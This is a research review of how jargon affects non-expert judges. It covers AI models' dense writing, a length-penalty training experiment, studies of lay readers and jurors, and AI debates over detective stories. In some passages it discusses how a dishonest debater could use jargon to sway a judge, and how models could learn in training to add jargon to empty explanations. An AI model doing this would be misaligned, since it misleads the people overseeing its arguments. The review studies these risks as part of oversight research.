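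Newer models do not always write more densely. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures of difficulty in each of the three settings). In eight comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Physics arXiv Blog takes this as a sign that readability is a training choice, but the comparison does not show what Anthropic changed or whether it was aiming for plainer wording.

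The study measured features linked to difficulty but did not test whether readers understood the models' replies. Some of those links are well supported, such as the finding that embedded clauses made contracts harder to recall. But the features mostly concern grammar and rare word pairs, so a text could score well on all seven measures and still be full of terms such as "MAP" and "multiplicity", or omit half of its argument.

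### What a length penalty does to a small model

Clark and colleagues suggest that two pressures encourage models to write densely. When models train on mathematics and code, a program can check and reward correct answers, so nobody has to understand the text. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once, which favours fitting more information into fewer words. Training on human feedback is a less likely cause, because earlier research found that it rewards longer answers.

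The researchers could not retrain a frontier model to test the idea, so they used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one sentence. If the event was mailing, the sender "he", the recipient "the kids" and the object "a book", it could write either of these:

> He mailed the kids a book.

> He mailed a book to the kids.

A program accepted both and calculated a reward:

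*R* = *c* × *f* − λ × *n*

Here *c* is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 otherwise, *f* is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. If λ is 0.03 and every word and full stop counts as one token, the first sentence has seven tokens and scores 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. The second has eight and scores 0.76.

For each description, the model produced 16 attempts. Training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If half the attempts were short sentences and half were long, the average would be 0.775, with each short sentence 0.015 above it and each long one 0.015 below. The difference is tiny, but it favours the short form every time, and training lasted 500 steps.

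Some runs also penalized the model, with strength β, for departing from its original behavior. The researchers derived that, when the two penalties balance, the odds of using a short form that saves Δ tokens should have risen by a factor of *e*^(λΔ/β). With λ at 0.03, β at 0.04 and one token saved, the factor is about 2.1. A model that started out using the short form half the time would end up using it about 68% of the time, or about 92% if λ were 0.1. With β at zero there is no balancing point, and the preference can keep growing as long as training continues.

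The results followed this pattern. With the second penalty, the model used more short forms as λ rose. Without it, every run with a length penalty ended up preferring short forms almost exclusively, and omitted "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions used for training. Runs with neither penalty ended with anywhere from 0% to 100% short forms, so the consistent preference for them came from the length penalty.

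People are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. A model that always omits it leaves it out even in the sentences where readers would find it most useful.

The researchers then tested constructions that they had not used in training:

| Longer form | Shorter form | Did the penalty favour the shorter form? |
|---|---|---|
| sure that the door was locked | sure the door was locked | Yes |
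| slowly so that we could follow | slowly so we could follow | Yes |
| the roof of the old house | the old house's roof | Only with β at zero |
| it was hit by a falling branch | a falling branch hit it | No |
| left early in order to catch the train | left early to catch the train | No |
| all of the cookies | all the cookies | Little room to change, because the model already favoured it |

The length penalty had no effect on how often the model used active instead of passive sentences, even though the active version usually saves two tokens, twice as many as dropping "that". The model seems to have learned to omit "that" in new places more than to write concisely in general. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. It is much weaker evidence that such penalties produced the style of frontier models, and it did not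 test stacked nouns or verbs made from nouns.

### Phrases that a reader cannot look up

In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 wrote that every test "was verified red against the original", a phrase it used four times. Programmers call a failing test "red", so the model presumably meant that each new test had failed on the original code, as it should if it detects the bug. The simulated owner could see the model's messages but not the test runs the phrase referred to.

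Phrases like this can be harder for an outsider to understand than established jargon. A glossary of programming terms might explain "red", but it will not include "verified red". In a chat, GPT-5.6 Sol described something as useful and "not really a gear trap", apparently meaning that it would not tempt a beginner into needless spending. A judge who has only a finished transcript cannot ask the model what it meant and must guess from the context.

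Clark and colleagues counted unattested pairs, which are any two neighbouring words that never appear together in the reference collection. Many of these pairs are easy to understand, and one of their examples comes from an ordinary sentence about how choosing a topic teaches independence. Because they did not count coined phrases separately, the high counts are compatible with frequent coining but do not show how common it is.

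### Misjudging the reader's level

A model that answers many kinds of people also has to judge how much each of them knows. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked 16 people, mostly with backgrounds in research, science or engineering, to explore scientific topics that were new to them. Each person used an ordinary chat interface and one with a slider that set the answer's complexity. GPT-5 mini wrote versions for the slider's five levels, aimed at readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher.

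Thirteen of the 16 participants found the ordinary chat inconsistent, with too much or too little information or jargon. Seven told the chatbot what level they wanted, including four who had not yet seen the slider. One described "a misalignment" between their own view of their understanding and the model's. When participants moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 less information and 12 a shorter answer. Ten said the slider's levels should differ more clearly.

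The researchers then asked GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and two configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer 98 scientific questions at all five levels. They defined jargon broadly, as any word outside a list of 3,000 familiar English words. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased its share of jargon at every step from the simplest version to the most advanced on only 46% of the questions. Five versions in random order would show that pattern less than 1% of the time, so the model was adjusting its vocabulary, but not reliably. Between the top two levels, its share of jargon rose on just 55% of the questions. The prompt specified the audience for each version, so the model's difficulty was in writing for that audience, not in guessing who it was.

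Length was much more consistent, with DeepSeek-V3.1 making each version longer than the one below it on 97 of the 98 questions. Most participants wanted shorter answers at the simpler levels, but shorter answers leave less room for the context an outsider needs. The plain version of the heart-drug advice had to be longer than the technical one to explain why the result was unreliable.

Readers can use a slider to correct a model's guess about what they know, but only if they realize the guess is wrong. A term such as "significance" looks familiar, so readers who don't know its technical meaning have no reason to adjust the slider.

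## Does jargon persuade lay readers or repel them?

A non-expert who cannot follow a technical text might distrust it, or might take the difficulty as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Researchers have found evidence of both reactions. Technical terms made people resist a message in some experiments, and made them more satisfied with explanations that explained nothing in others. Differences in the kinds of text the researchers used, and in what they asked readers about them, explain much of this conflict.

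### Resistance to technical wording

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues asked 650 US adults to read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and bioprinting (3D printing with living cells). Each paragraph introduced the technology, described how it worked and mentioned possible risks. Half the readers saw versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, including acronyms and the names of chemicals. The other half saw versions of the same length with simpler words in place of those terms.

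After each paragraph, people rated statements about how easy it was to read, such as "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me." On this 1-to-7 measure of processing fluency, paragraphs with jargon averaged 4.57 and paragraphs without it averaged 5.27.

The researchers expected readers to be less receptive when they found the text hard to read. According to the theory behind the experiment, people dislike mental effort and blame the bad feeling on whatever they are reading about, so a hard paragraph about surgical robots makes the robots seem riskier. The results fit this account. People who found the text easier were less inclined to resist the message, for instance by doubting its credibility or seeing it as an attempt to pressure them. People who resisted less also thought the technologies were less risky and supported them more.

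Through this chain, removing jargon raised support by only about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. That is the product of three figures: removing jargon raised fluency by 0.70 points, each extra point of fluency was associated with 0.31 points less resistance, and each point less of resistance was associated with 0.39 points more support. Bullock and colleagues call the effect large because their statistical model explained 21% of the variation in support, but that figure mainly reflects how closely people's answers to the different questions were correlated, and is a poor measure of how much the wording mattered. The later steps may also run in a different order, since someone who already disliked self-driving cars could have resisted the message for that reason.

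About half the readers in the jargon group could hover over a technical term to see a definition in the same words as the plain version. The definitions made no detectable difference to fluency. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, concluded in Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* that it is not enough for scientists to define their terms.

That conclusion holds for how easy a text feels to read, but the experiment did not test what readers understood. Stopping to look up a word interrupts reading, so people who do it may find the text no easier and still understand more of it. The article also does not report how many readers used the definitions. People who had access to them supported the technologies 0.22 points more, a larger difference than the 0.08 points that Bullock and colleagues attributed to jargon's effects on fluency and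 resistance. A glossary may therefore help a judge check an argument even if it doesn't make the argument feel easier to read.

*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) used answers from the same 650 people, so it does not independently confirm the first paper. In it, jargon affected how far readers identified with the scientific community, which in turn affected their interest in science and their sense of understanding it. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* provides better support. In that study, 1,192 people read texts with varying amounts of jargon, and they thought better of the author's integrity and goodwill when the text avoided it.

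### Jargon in place of a cause

The idea that technical language can make a weak explanation seem better comes from research on neuroscience. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant neuroscience added. The bad explanations were circular, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes how the neuroscience only restated what the reader already knew in technical terms. According to Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, people were more satisfied with explanations that contained neuroscience, even though it had no bearing on the explanations' logic.

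Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, extended this work to other sciences in nine experiments with 6,698 people. One topic was why some sweets give off light when crushed. A circular explanation restated the fact: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A complete one described how crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the material absorbs and gives off again as light. A minimal one gave only part of this mechanism.

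The researchers wrote each explanation in three ways. One version was plain, another added jargon to the plain text, and a third replaced plain words with jargon while keeping the length about the same. In the third version, the circular explanation became "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released." Readers then rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was, on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the first three experiments, each of which had more than 700 participants and used one type of explanation:

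| | Plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction** | | | |
| Circular | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Minimal | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Complete | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| **Comprehensibility** | | | |
| Circular | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Minimal | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Complete | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.4 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. It made nearly all the explanations seem harder to understand, although the small drop for circular explanations with added jargon could be due to chance. So readers could be more satisfied with an explanation they found harder to understand.

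Length contributes to such effects, since *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that people prefer longer explanations. But length cannot be the whole cause, because jargon also made circular explanations more satisfying when it replaced plain words without making the explanations longer.

In the table, readers also seem worse at telling good explanations from bad ones when jargon is present. Complete explanations scored 1.6 points higher than circular ones with plain wording, but only 0.8 points higher with jargon, whether added or substituted. These figures compare separate groups of readers, but a later experiment with 1,014 people tested both types of explanation together and found the same pattern. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.8 points and left satisfaction with complete ones about the same.

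Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice when a plain explanation leaves something out, but assume that an unfamiliar term supplies the missing part. Suppose someone asks an AI system why a website slows down every evening. "Because it handles requests less quickly then" is obviously no answer. "Because of throughput degradation" sounds better, but throughput is the rate at which the site handles requests, so the answer is just as empty. A reader who doesn't know the word may assume that an engineer would understand the cause from it.

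To test this idea, the researchers asked readers to rate the extent to which each explanation had gaps. Jargon made circular explanations seem much more complete, and this statistically accounted for a little over half of the gain in satisfaction. Readers rated the gaps just before they rated their satisfaction, so the first rating may have influenced the second.

Stronger evidence comes from two further experiments, in which the researchers replaced real terms with meaningless ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis". Readers still found circular explanations with these words more satisfying than plain ones, so they did not need to learn anything from the jargon to prefer it. In the second of these experiments, the explanations appeared as social media posts and each person rated only one, which made it harder to guess that the study was about jargon.

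Jargon made writers seem expert whether or not their explanations were complete, but it did not make the complete explanations more satisfying. The appearance of expertise therefore cannot explain the results by itself.

Readers could be satisfied with an explanation without feeling ready to decide. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2024), an earlier report on the first three experiments, found that jargon made readers less confident in their own judgment, however complete the explanation was, and more inclined to seek an expert's advice. Seeking advice protects people who have an expert to ask, but the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment are not allowed to consult one. People who want help also do not always ask for it. *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds* (ExpertFile, 2026) reports that office jargon made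 employees less confident and less likely to request information from colleagues.

### Asking readers to explain

If jargon hides gaps in an explanation, a task that exposes those gaps should make the jargon less appealing. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this with two tasks. In one experiment, readers rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and rated it again. The question asked for a detail that only the complete explanation contained, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Among people who had read circular explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55.

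In the other experiment, 512 people read circular explanations and then tried to explain the same phenomena in their own words. Afterward, their satisfaction with the technical versions fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. This reduced jargon's advantage from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

Someone who tries to explain the slow website in this way has little to write except "throughput degradation". Among the 374 of Cruz and Lombrozo's readers who made a genuine attempt at an explanation, only 22% of the explanations written after a technical text contained any jargon.

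It is less clear whether these tasks help readers tell good explanations from bad ones. The follow-up question lowered satisfaction with technical explanations by about 0.2 points whether they were circular or complete, so it reduced jargon's unfair advantage without widening the gap between circular and complete explanations. The experiment in which people wrote their own explanations did not include complete explanations for comparison. A judge who struggled to explain a sound but difficult argument might mark it down too.

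After reading jargon, people also expected others to think well of their explanations, but they became more modest once they had written them. A further 421 people then rated the explanations. For writers who had dropped the jargon, the correlation between their expectations and these ratings rose from 0.06 before writing to 0.16 afterwards, which is still weak. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They had predicted that people would overrate their explanations after reading jargon, but people underrated them in every group.

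Technical wording also swayed the raters. They scored explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than those based on plain texts, although all the writers had started from circular explanations. A supervisor who reviews judges' written reasons could make the same mistake by favouring a judge who repeats a term over one who admits that it explains nothing.

### Why the results differ

The two groups of experiments largely agree on how hard jargon feels. Bullock and colleagues found lower fluency, and Cruz and Lombrozo found lower comprehensibility for almost every kind of explanation. The experiments differ on whether readers responded favourably, but they measured different responses. A person can be satisfied with an account of how a surgical robot works and still oppose its use.

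The quality of the texts explains more of the difference. Bullock and colleagues' paragraphs described how each technology worked, so they were closer to Cruz and Lombrozo's minimal or complete explanations than to the circular ones. For minimal and complete explanations, replacing plain words with jargon reduced satisfaction by 0.3 to 0.4 points, as the experiments on resistance would predict. Shulman, who worked on those experiments, later co-wrote a commentary on Cruz and Lombrozo's results, *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025). The commentary does not dispute the new findings and treats them as progress on the question of when scientists should use technical language.

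Jargon can also have opposite effects on the same reader. Shulman and Bullock showed 393 people messages about Covid-19, flood risk or US emergency policy, with or without 20 technical terms. The researchers collected the answers in March and April 2020, when most US states were going into lockdown. Jargon lowered fluency by 0.74 points for emergency policy and 0.47 for floods, but had no clear effect for Covid-19. Lower fluency went with lower credibility. Yet among readers who found the text equally easy, those who saw jargon rated it 0.35 points more credible. The two effects can be added:

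| Topic | Change in credibility through fluency | Remaining effect of jargon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency policy | −0.22 | +0.35 | +0.13 |
| Flood risk | −0.16 | +0.35 | +0.19 |
| Covid-19 | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.40 |

On these figures, jargon made the messages slightly more credible overall. Shulman and Bullock say that it reduced persuasion for the two less urgent topics, but they are describing only its effect through fluency. The totals for individual topics are rough, because the researchers assumed that the rest of jargon's effect was the same for all three. The split between the two effects is also uncertain, since people who trust science may find scientific text both easier to read and more credible.

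Bullock and colleagues' 2019 article reports only the effects of jargon on resistance, perceived risk and support that pass through fluency. If jargon also made the paragraphs more persuasive by making them seem authoritative, that effect would not appear in the results. The evidence that jargon feels difficult is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people reject a message.

### The reader's motive

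Shulman and Bullock attribute the Covid-19 result to motivation. They argue that people who badly want information concentrate on a message's content and care less about its style. But news coverage had probably made many of the Covid-19 terms familiar by late March 2020, which would also explain why they did not make the text feel harder.

Huang and Wang (2024), in *Overcoming Confirmation Bias in Misinformation Correction*, tested motive more directly by asking some readers to focus on accuracy, asking others to focus on making a good social impression, and giving the rest no particular aim. All of them read a correction of false claims about climate change, written either with or without jargon. Jargon made the correction less effective for readers with no aim and made no difference for those focused on their social impression. It made the correction more effective for readers focused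 on accuracy, apparently because they felt less anger, read more carefully and found the message more credible.

A judge of AI arguments is supposed to aim for accuracy, so this last group is the closest match. The result is only partly reassuring, because the correction was true. Jargon could also help a false message if careful readers treat it as a mark of credibility, but it might not if they use the terms to examine the reasoning. Huang and Wang's experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

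### The kind of jargon

Many of the technical terms in Bullock and colleagues' paragraphs named a material or a device, and a reader could miss one and still know what the sentence was about. Cruz and Lombrozo, by contrast, often used a technical term in place of a cause. In one of their circular explanations, scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair" (a process that mends damaged DNA). A term used this way looks like a mechanism, so it seems more likely than an acronym for a component to keep readers from noticing a gap in the explanation.

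Clearly irrelevant jargon may have little appeal. Earlier researchers had found that people prefer explanations that include irrelevant terms from a more basic science, such as chemistry terms in an explanation of a biological process. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this result in three experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought or may be changing over time.

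*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) also reports results that differ from the original neuroscience findings. Undergraduates gave the highest ratings to good explanations without superfluous neuroscience. They were right to prefer these, but students in a science class may be better than most people at spotting irrelevant material.

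Given these results, we can't assume that every technical term will impress every reader. They cast less doubt on Cruz and Lombrozo's main finding, which the pair repeated in several large experiments, publishing their plans for each one in advance. But one team ran all nine experiments, using the same five topics. Cruz and Lombrozo also expect more sceptical or better-informed readers to respond differently, because they might not assume that a term is relevant.

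### Liking, belief and discrimination

Most of these experiments cannot show whether jargon makes judges less accurate, because each used only messages that deserved belief or only messages that did not. In *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, for example, researchers in 2024 showed 900 adults in Singapore either false claims about Covid-19 vaccines or genetically modified food, or an unrelated text. Some versions of the claims had a formal tone, structured reasoning and made-up statistics. Participants rated these versions 0.38 standard deviations more credible than the plain ones, and about as credible as the unrelated text. The advantage largely disappeared when the message also accused the authorities of censorship.

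The experiment shows that scientific style can make false health claims more credible. The researchers changed all the features of that style at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from vocabulary. They also didn't test true health claims, which the same style might have made more credible by the same amount.

The main experiments differ in what they can reveal about discrimination:

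| Experiments | What people read | What they judged | Evidence on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | Factual descriptions | Ease, resistance, risk, support | None |
| Shulman and Bullock | Factual messages | Ease, resistance, credibility, risk | None |
| Huang and Wang | Corrections of false claims | Credibility, support for climate policy | None |
| *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* | False health claims | Credibility, risk, intentions | None |
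| Cruz and Lombrozo | Circular and complete explanations | Satisfaction, comprehensibility, gaps | Indirect, from differences in ratings |
| Weisberg's side-by-side comparisons | A good and a bad explanation together | Which was better | Direct, for quality |

The studies in the last two rows tested whether people could recognize a good explanation, which differs from judging accuracy because a true claim can have a circular explanation and a detailed explanation can be false. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers also gave ratings rather than accepting or rejecting anything. Jargon halved the difference in ratings between circular and complete explanations, but how many wrong verdicts this would cause depends on how high a rating a judge requires before accepting.

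The side-by-side comparisons are the closest of these experiments to an AI debate. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes them as part of a later series of studies by Weisberg and colleagues. People usually chose the good explanation over the bad one, but they had trouble when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In a debate, that would correspond to a dishonest side using technical language against an honest side speaking plainly. Advising only the honest debater to avoid jargon could then put it at a disadvantage, unless it also pointed out that its opponent's terms explained nothing.

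Banning technical vocabulary might not solve the problem either. The same series of studies found that any reference to the brain made an explanation more appealing, even without jargon. A debater could follow the ban and still mention the brain instead of giving a cause.

Cruz and Lombrozo point out that AI models produce explanations people find engaging, which don't always help them understand, and that models could learn in training to include jargon for its appeal. In their data, the incentive to do so would be strongest for empty explanations, because adding jargon raised their rating from 2.8 to 3.5 but did not improve the rating of complete ones.

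## Jurors and technical expert testimony

Jurors who must choose between opposing experts are probably the longest-studied non-expert judges. In lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, for instance, US jurors have heard scientists disagree about whether it caused a plaintiff's cancer. In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans (2025) quotes an objection that Learned Hand, later a federal judge, raised in 1901: courts call experts because jurors lack the relevant experience, and then ask those same jurors to decide which expert is right.

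### The novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks whether novices can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining novices. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't check whether it is true. Sometimes the obstacle is vocabulary, but novices may also be unable to check a statement they understand. If a witness testifies that a chemical causes hepatomegaly, jurors could learn from a glossary that this means an enlarged liver, but they still wouldn't know whether the chemical causes it. Novices are also ill-equipped to judge how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, especially when the other expert denies that it does.

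Jurors can still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more about the subject. This inference fails when a reply does not address the objection, and the experiments with circular explanations suggest that jargon can make this harder to notice. A quick, smooth reply is even weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

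Novices can also consider experts' credentials and financial interests. Credentials show that established experts approved of someone's training, so they are only as reliable as those experts. Financial interests may give a witness a reason to mislead. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs that found 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But comparing interests does not help a novice choose between experts who both have them, and a bias shared by a whole field is hard for outsiders to detect.

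Agreement among other experts counts for less if they copy one another. Suppose that expert X endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. X's endorsement then doubles the odds that a claim is true, because 80 ÷ 40 = 2. If expert Y agrees, the odds rise by a further factor of:

P(Y agrees | X endorses the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X endorses the claim and it is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and investigated independently, this factor is also 2, and the odds have quadrupled. If Y follows X 90% of the time whether or not X is right, the factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. However, Y may have chosen carefully whom to follow, which would be some evidence that X is reliable. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's formal case rests on an illegitimate assumption.

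Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence available. Most people cannot calculate the date of an eclipse years ahead, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Jurors, however, cannot investigate the witnesses' past predictions, and some questions, such as what caused one person's cancer, may never become easy to check.

In a debate between two copies of the same AI model, credentials, track records and incentives can't help a judge decide which side to trust, because they are the same for both. Agreement from further copies is little help either, since they would probably share the errors of the side they agreed with. The judge has only the arguments and replies to go on, and these are where jargon can do the most damage.

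### When jurors rely on credentials

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether jurors rely on an expert's credentials when they cannot follow the evidence. They showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a fictional trial. The plaintiff claimed that exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Each side called one expert, and the only issue was whether PCBs had caused his cancer.

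The plaintiff's expert gave either simple or complex testimony. In the simple version, the expert said a study had found liver disease in animals. In the complex version, the expert listed "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The complex version also had harder grammar and explanations, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of jargon. The researchers separately varied the expert's credentials. The stronger credentials included degrees from prestigious universities and 45 articles on cancer, and the weaker ones included degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer articles. The defence expert always had strong credentials and gave complex testimony.

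| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who voted for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Complex testimony, weaker credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Simple testimony, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Simple testimony, weaker credentials | 83% | 70% |

In a study by Cooper and colleagues, strong credentials made an expert much more convincing to jurors when the testimony was complex. When it was simple, the expert with weaker credentials was somewhat more convincing, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that jurors who could not assess the content used credentials as a shortcut.

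The results may also help explain why jargon persuades some readers and repels others. Complex language made the expert with strong credentials more convincing, raising the average estimate from 53% to 96%. It seemed to make the other expert less convincing, although this difference was not statistically significant. People may take difficult language as a sign of knowledge mainly when they already believe the speaker is an expert.

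The evidence for the effect on verdicts is weaker than the article suggests. Cooper and colleagues used Fisher's exact test and report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between 91% and 64%. But the groups were small. The percentages correspond to about 11 votes out of 12 and 10 out of 16, for which the same test gives a p-value of about 0.18. The jurors' estimates of whether PCBs caused the illness are better evidence of an effect.

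Credentials also cannot fully explain the 91%, because the two experts in that group were equally eminent and equally hard to follow. Something else must have favoured the plaintiff, perhaps sympathy or the evidence itself.

The experiment also did not show that complex testimony reduced understanding, even though people in a pilot study had rated it much harder to understand than the simple version (9.3 out of 10, compared with 5.2). Jurors in all four groups did about equally well on a ten-question true-or-false test. They averaged 7.3, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

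Real jurors appear to pay more attention to content than this experiment might suggest. Hans describes a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may submit questions to witnesses. Only 5.8% of the jurors' 257 questions to experts were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. In recorded deliberations, jurors discussed the substance of the testimony, and those who understood it best helped the others. Credentials may still have influenced the verdicts, however, since the questions show only what jurors wanted to know.

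### Fraud testimony with and without jargon

In 2026, Olivia Bullock, who led the experiment on surgical robots and self-driving cars, published a study of jargon in court. Braccia, a former prosecutor, describes it in *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* More than 1,000 people read a fictional transcript of expert testimony in a financial fraud case. One version used terms such as "insolvency litigation" and "escheatment reporting". The other, which was the same length, used "bankruptcy trials" and "property reporting". Participants then gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it.

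Jargon made the testimony feel harder to process, and people who found it harder were more likely to vote guilty. They were also less confident in their decisions, felt less capable of serving as jurors and trusted the judicial system less. Bullock's explanation, which resembles the one for the 2019 results, is that people can mistake their discomfort with the language for suspicion of the defendant.

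The University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026) attributes the extra guilty verdicts to jargon itself. Neither this article nor Braccia gives the share of each group that voted guilty. Those figures matter because jargon might also affect verdicts in ways other than making testimony hard to read, as it did with credibility in Shulman and Bullock's experiment.

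Simplifying the wording may also have changed the evidence. For example, the simple version replaced "fraudulent conveyances" with "debt transfers", which removes the suggestion of fraud. Some readers of the technical version may have voted guilty because it sounded more incriminating, whether or not they found it difficult. The testimony in Cooper and colleagues' study had a similar problem. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged its two versions equivalent, but in the published sample, only the simple one mentions liver disease in humans.

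### Verdicts without an answer key

Neither experiment had a correct verdict, so neither could measure accuracy. Cooper and colleagues adapted their case from several real lawsuits and did not designate either side as right. Bullock compared people's responses to differently worded versions of the same fictional testimony. A higher rate of guilty votes does not establish Bullock's claim, quoted by the University of Florida, that people "are making bad decisions". To test whether jargon made people worse at telling which side the evidence favored, the researchers would have needed a second case in which it favored the other side.

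It is hard to measure how accurate juries are in real trials because, as Hans notes, many cases have no single correct answer. Different juries have reached opposite verdicts about Roundup, for example. Researchers therefore often ask judges what they would have decided. In a 1966 study, judges agreed with 78% of jury verdicts. Disagreement is about as common in simple trials as in complex ones, which suggests that difficult evidence is not its main cause. But a judge and a jury can agree and both be wrong. Only about 7% of US federal judges majored in science or technology, so the same testimony may mislead both.

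The legal scholar Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials in detail and considered 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. In an asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The jurors understood this testimony, but the defence called nobody to explain that the disease's course varies, and the jury set damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest. A debate between AI systems could fail in the same way if the honest side overlooked an objection.

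### What courts have tried

Courts have rewritten the instructions that judges give jurors. Randall, Xu and colleagues (2017) cite an old California instruction that read, "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." The newer version reads, "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember."

Simplifying jury instructions has had mixed results. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* summarizes a 2017 analysis by Baguley, McKimmie and Masser, which compared 121 instructions from 75 studies with more than 12,000 participants in total. When an instruction involved simpler concepts or contained less supplementary information, mock jurors' verdicts were more likely to lean the way the instruction favoured. Simpler language did not have this effect. For example, jurors know both words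 in "reasonable doubt" but must still work out how much doubt is enough.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that plain language improved people's recall of contracts, because the researchers measured different things. Jurors might understand an instruction better without changing their verdict. The 2017 analysis also compared instructions from different trials, so other differences between the trials could have hidden the effect of wording. In that analysis, shorter instructions were associated with harsher verdicts, whatever their content, so simplification may have a drawback. The researchers suggest that people feel less doubt when they have less to consider.

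An opposing expert is the usual safeguard against bad testimony, and the closest parallel to an opponent in an AI debate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that opposing experts and cross-examination only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research. In one experiment that Hans describes, mock jurors could tell better research from worse, but hearing an opposing expert did not improve this ability and made them more sceptical of good and bad research alike. Opposing experts reduced jurors' trust in fingerprint evidence more when they disputed the match itself than when they described the method's error rates, but this loss of trust does not show that jurors became better at telling good evidence from bad.

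Bullock recommends giving jurors glossaries and plain-language summaries of expert testimony. Hans and colleagues tested a glossary as part of a notebook that also contained the experts' slides. Their mock jurors watched a one-hour trial in which two experts disagreed about DNA evidence. Notebooks and checklists improved understanding, but the experiment did not test the glossary separately from the slides. Discussion with other jurors also helped, especially for people with less formal education. Taking notes and asking questions did not help, although both have in other studies.

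The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* (2018) concludes that discussion helps jurors remember evidence more than it helps them understand legal directions. It also describes a large field experiment in which none of the methods tested, including note-taking and written directions, improved real jurors' comprehension. Many of those jurors completed the questionnaire at home several days after the trial, so they may have understood more in court than they could remember.

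## Jargon added to AI debates about detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested whether jargon and three other rhetorical devices can change the verdict in an AI debate. They used detective puzzles, which have a known culprit, unlike the cases in the courtroom studies. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and a person who had not read the story decided which accusation was right. The researchers gave each device sometimes to the debater accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other debater.

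### Four stories in six turns

The stories come from a collection of 191 short mysteries that Del and Fishel (2022) assembled in *True Detective* to test the reasoning of AI models. The mysteries are from a puzzle website that asks authors to write for readers at a US sixth- to eighth-grade level, or roughly 11 to 14 years old. The puzzles are hard despite their simple vocabulary. People choose the right answer on their first attempt 47% of the time, compared with 24% for random guessing.

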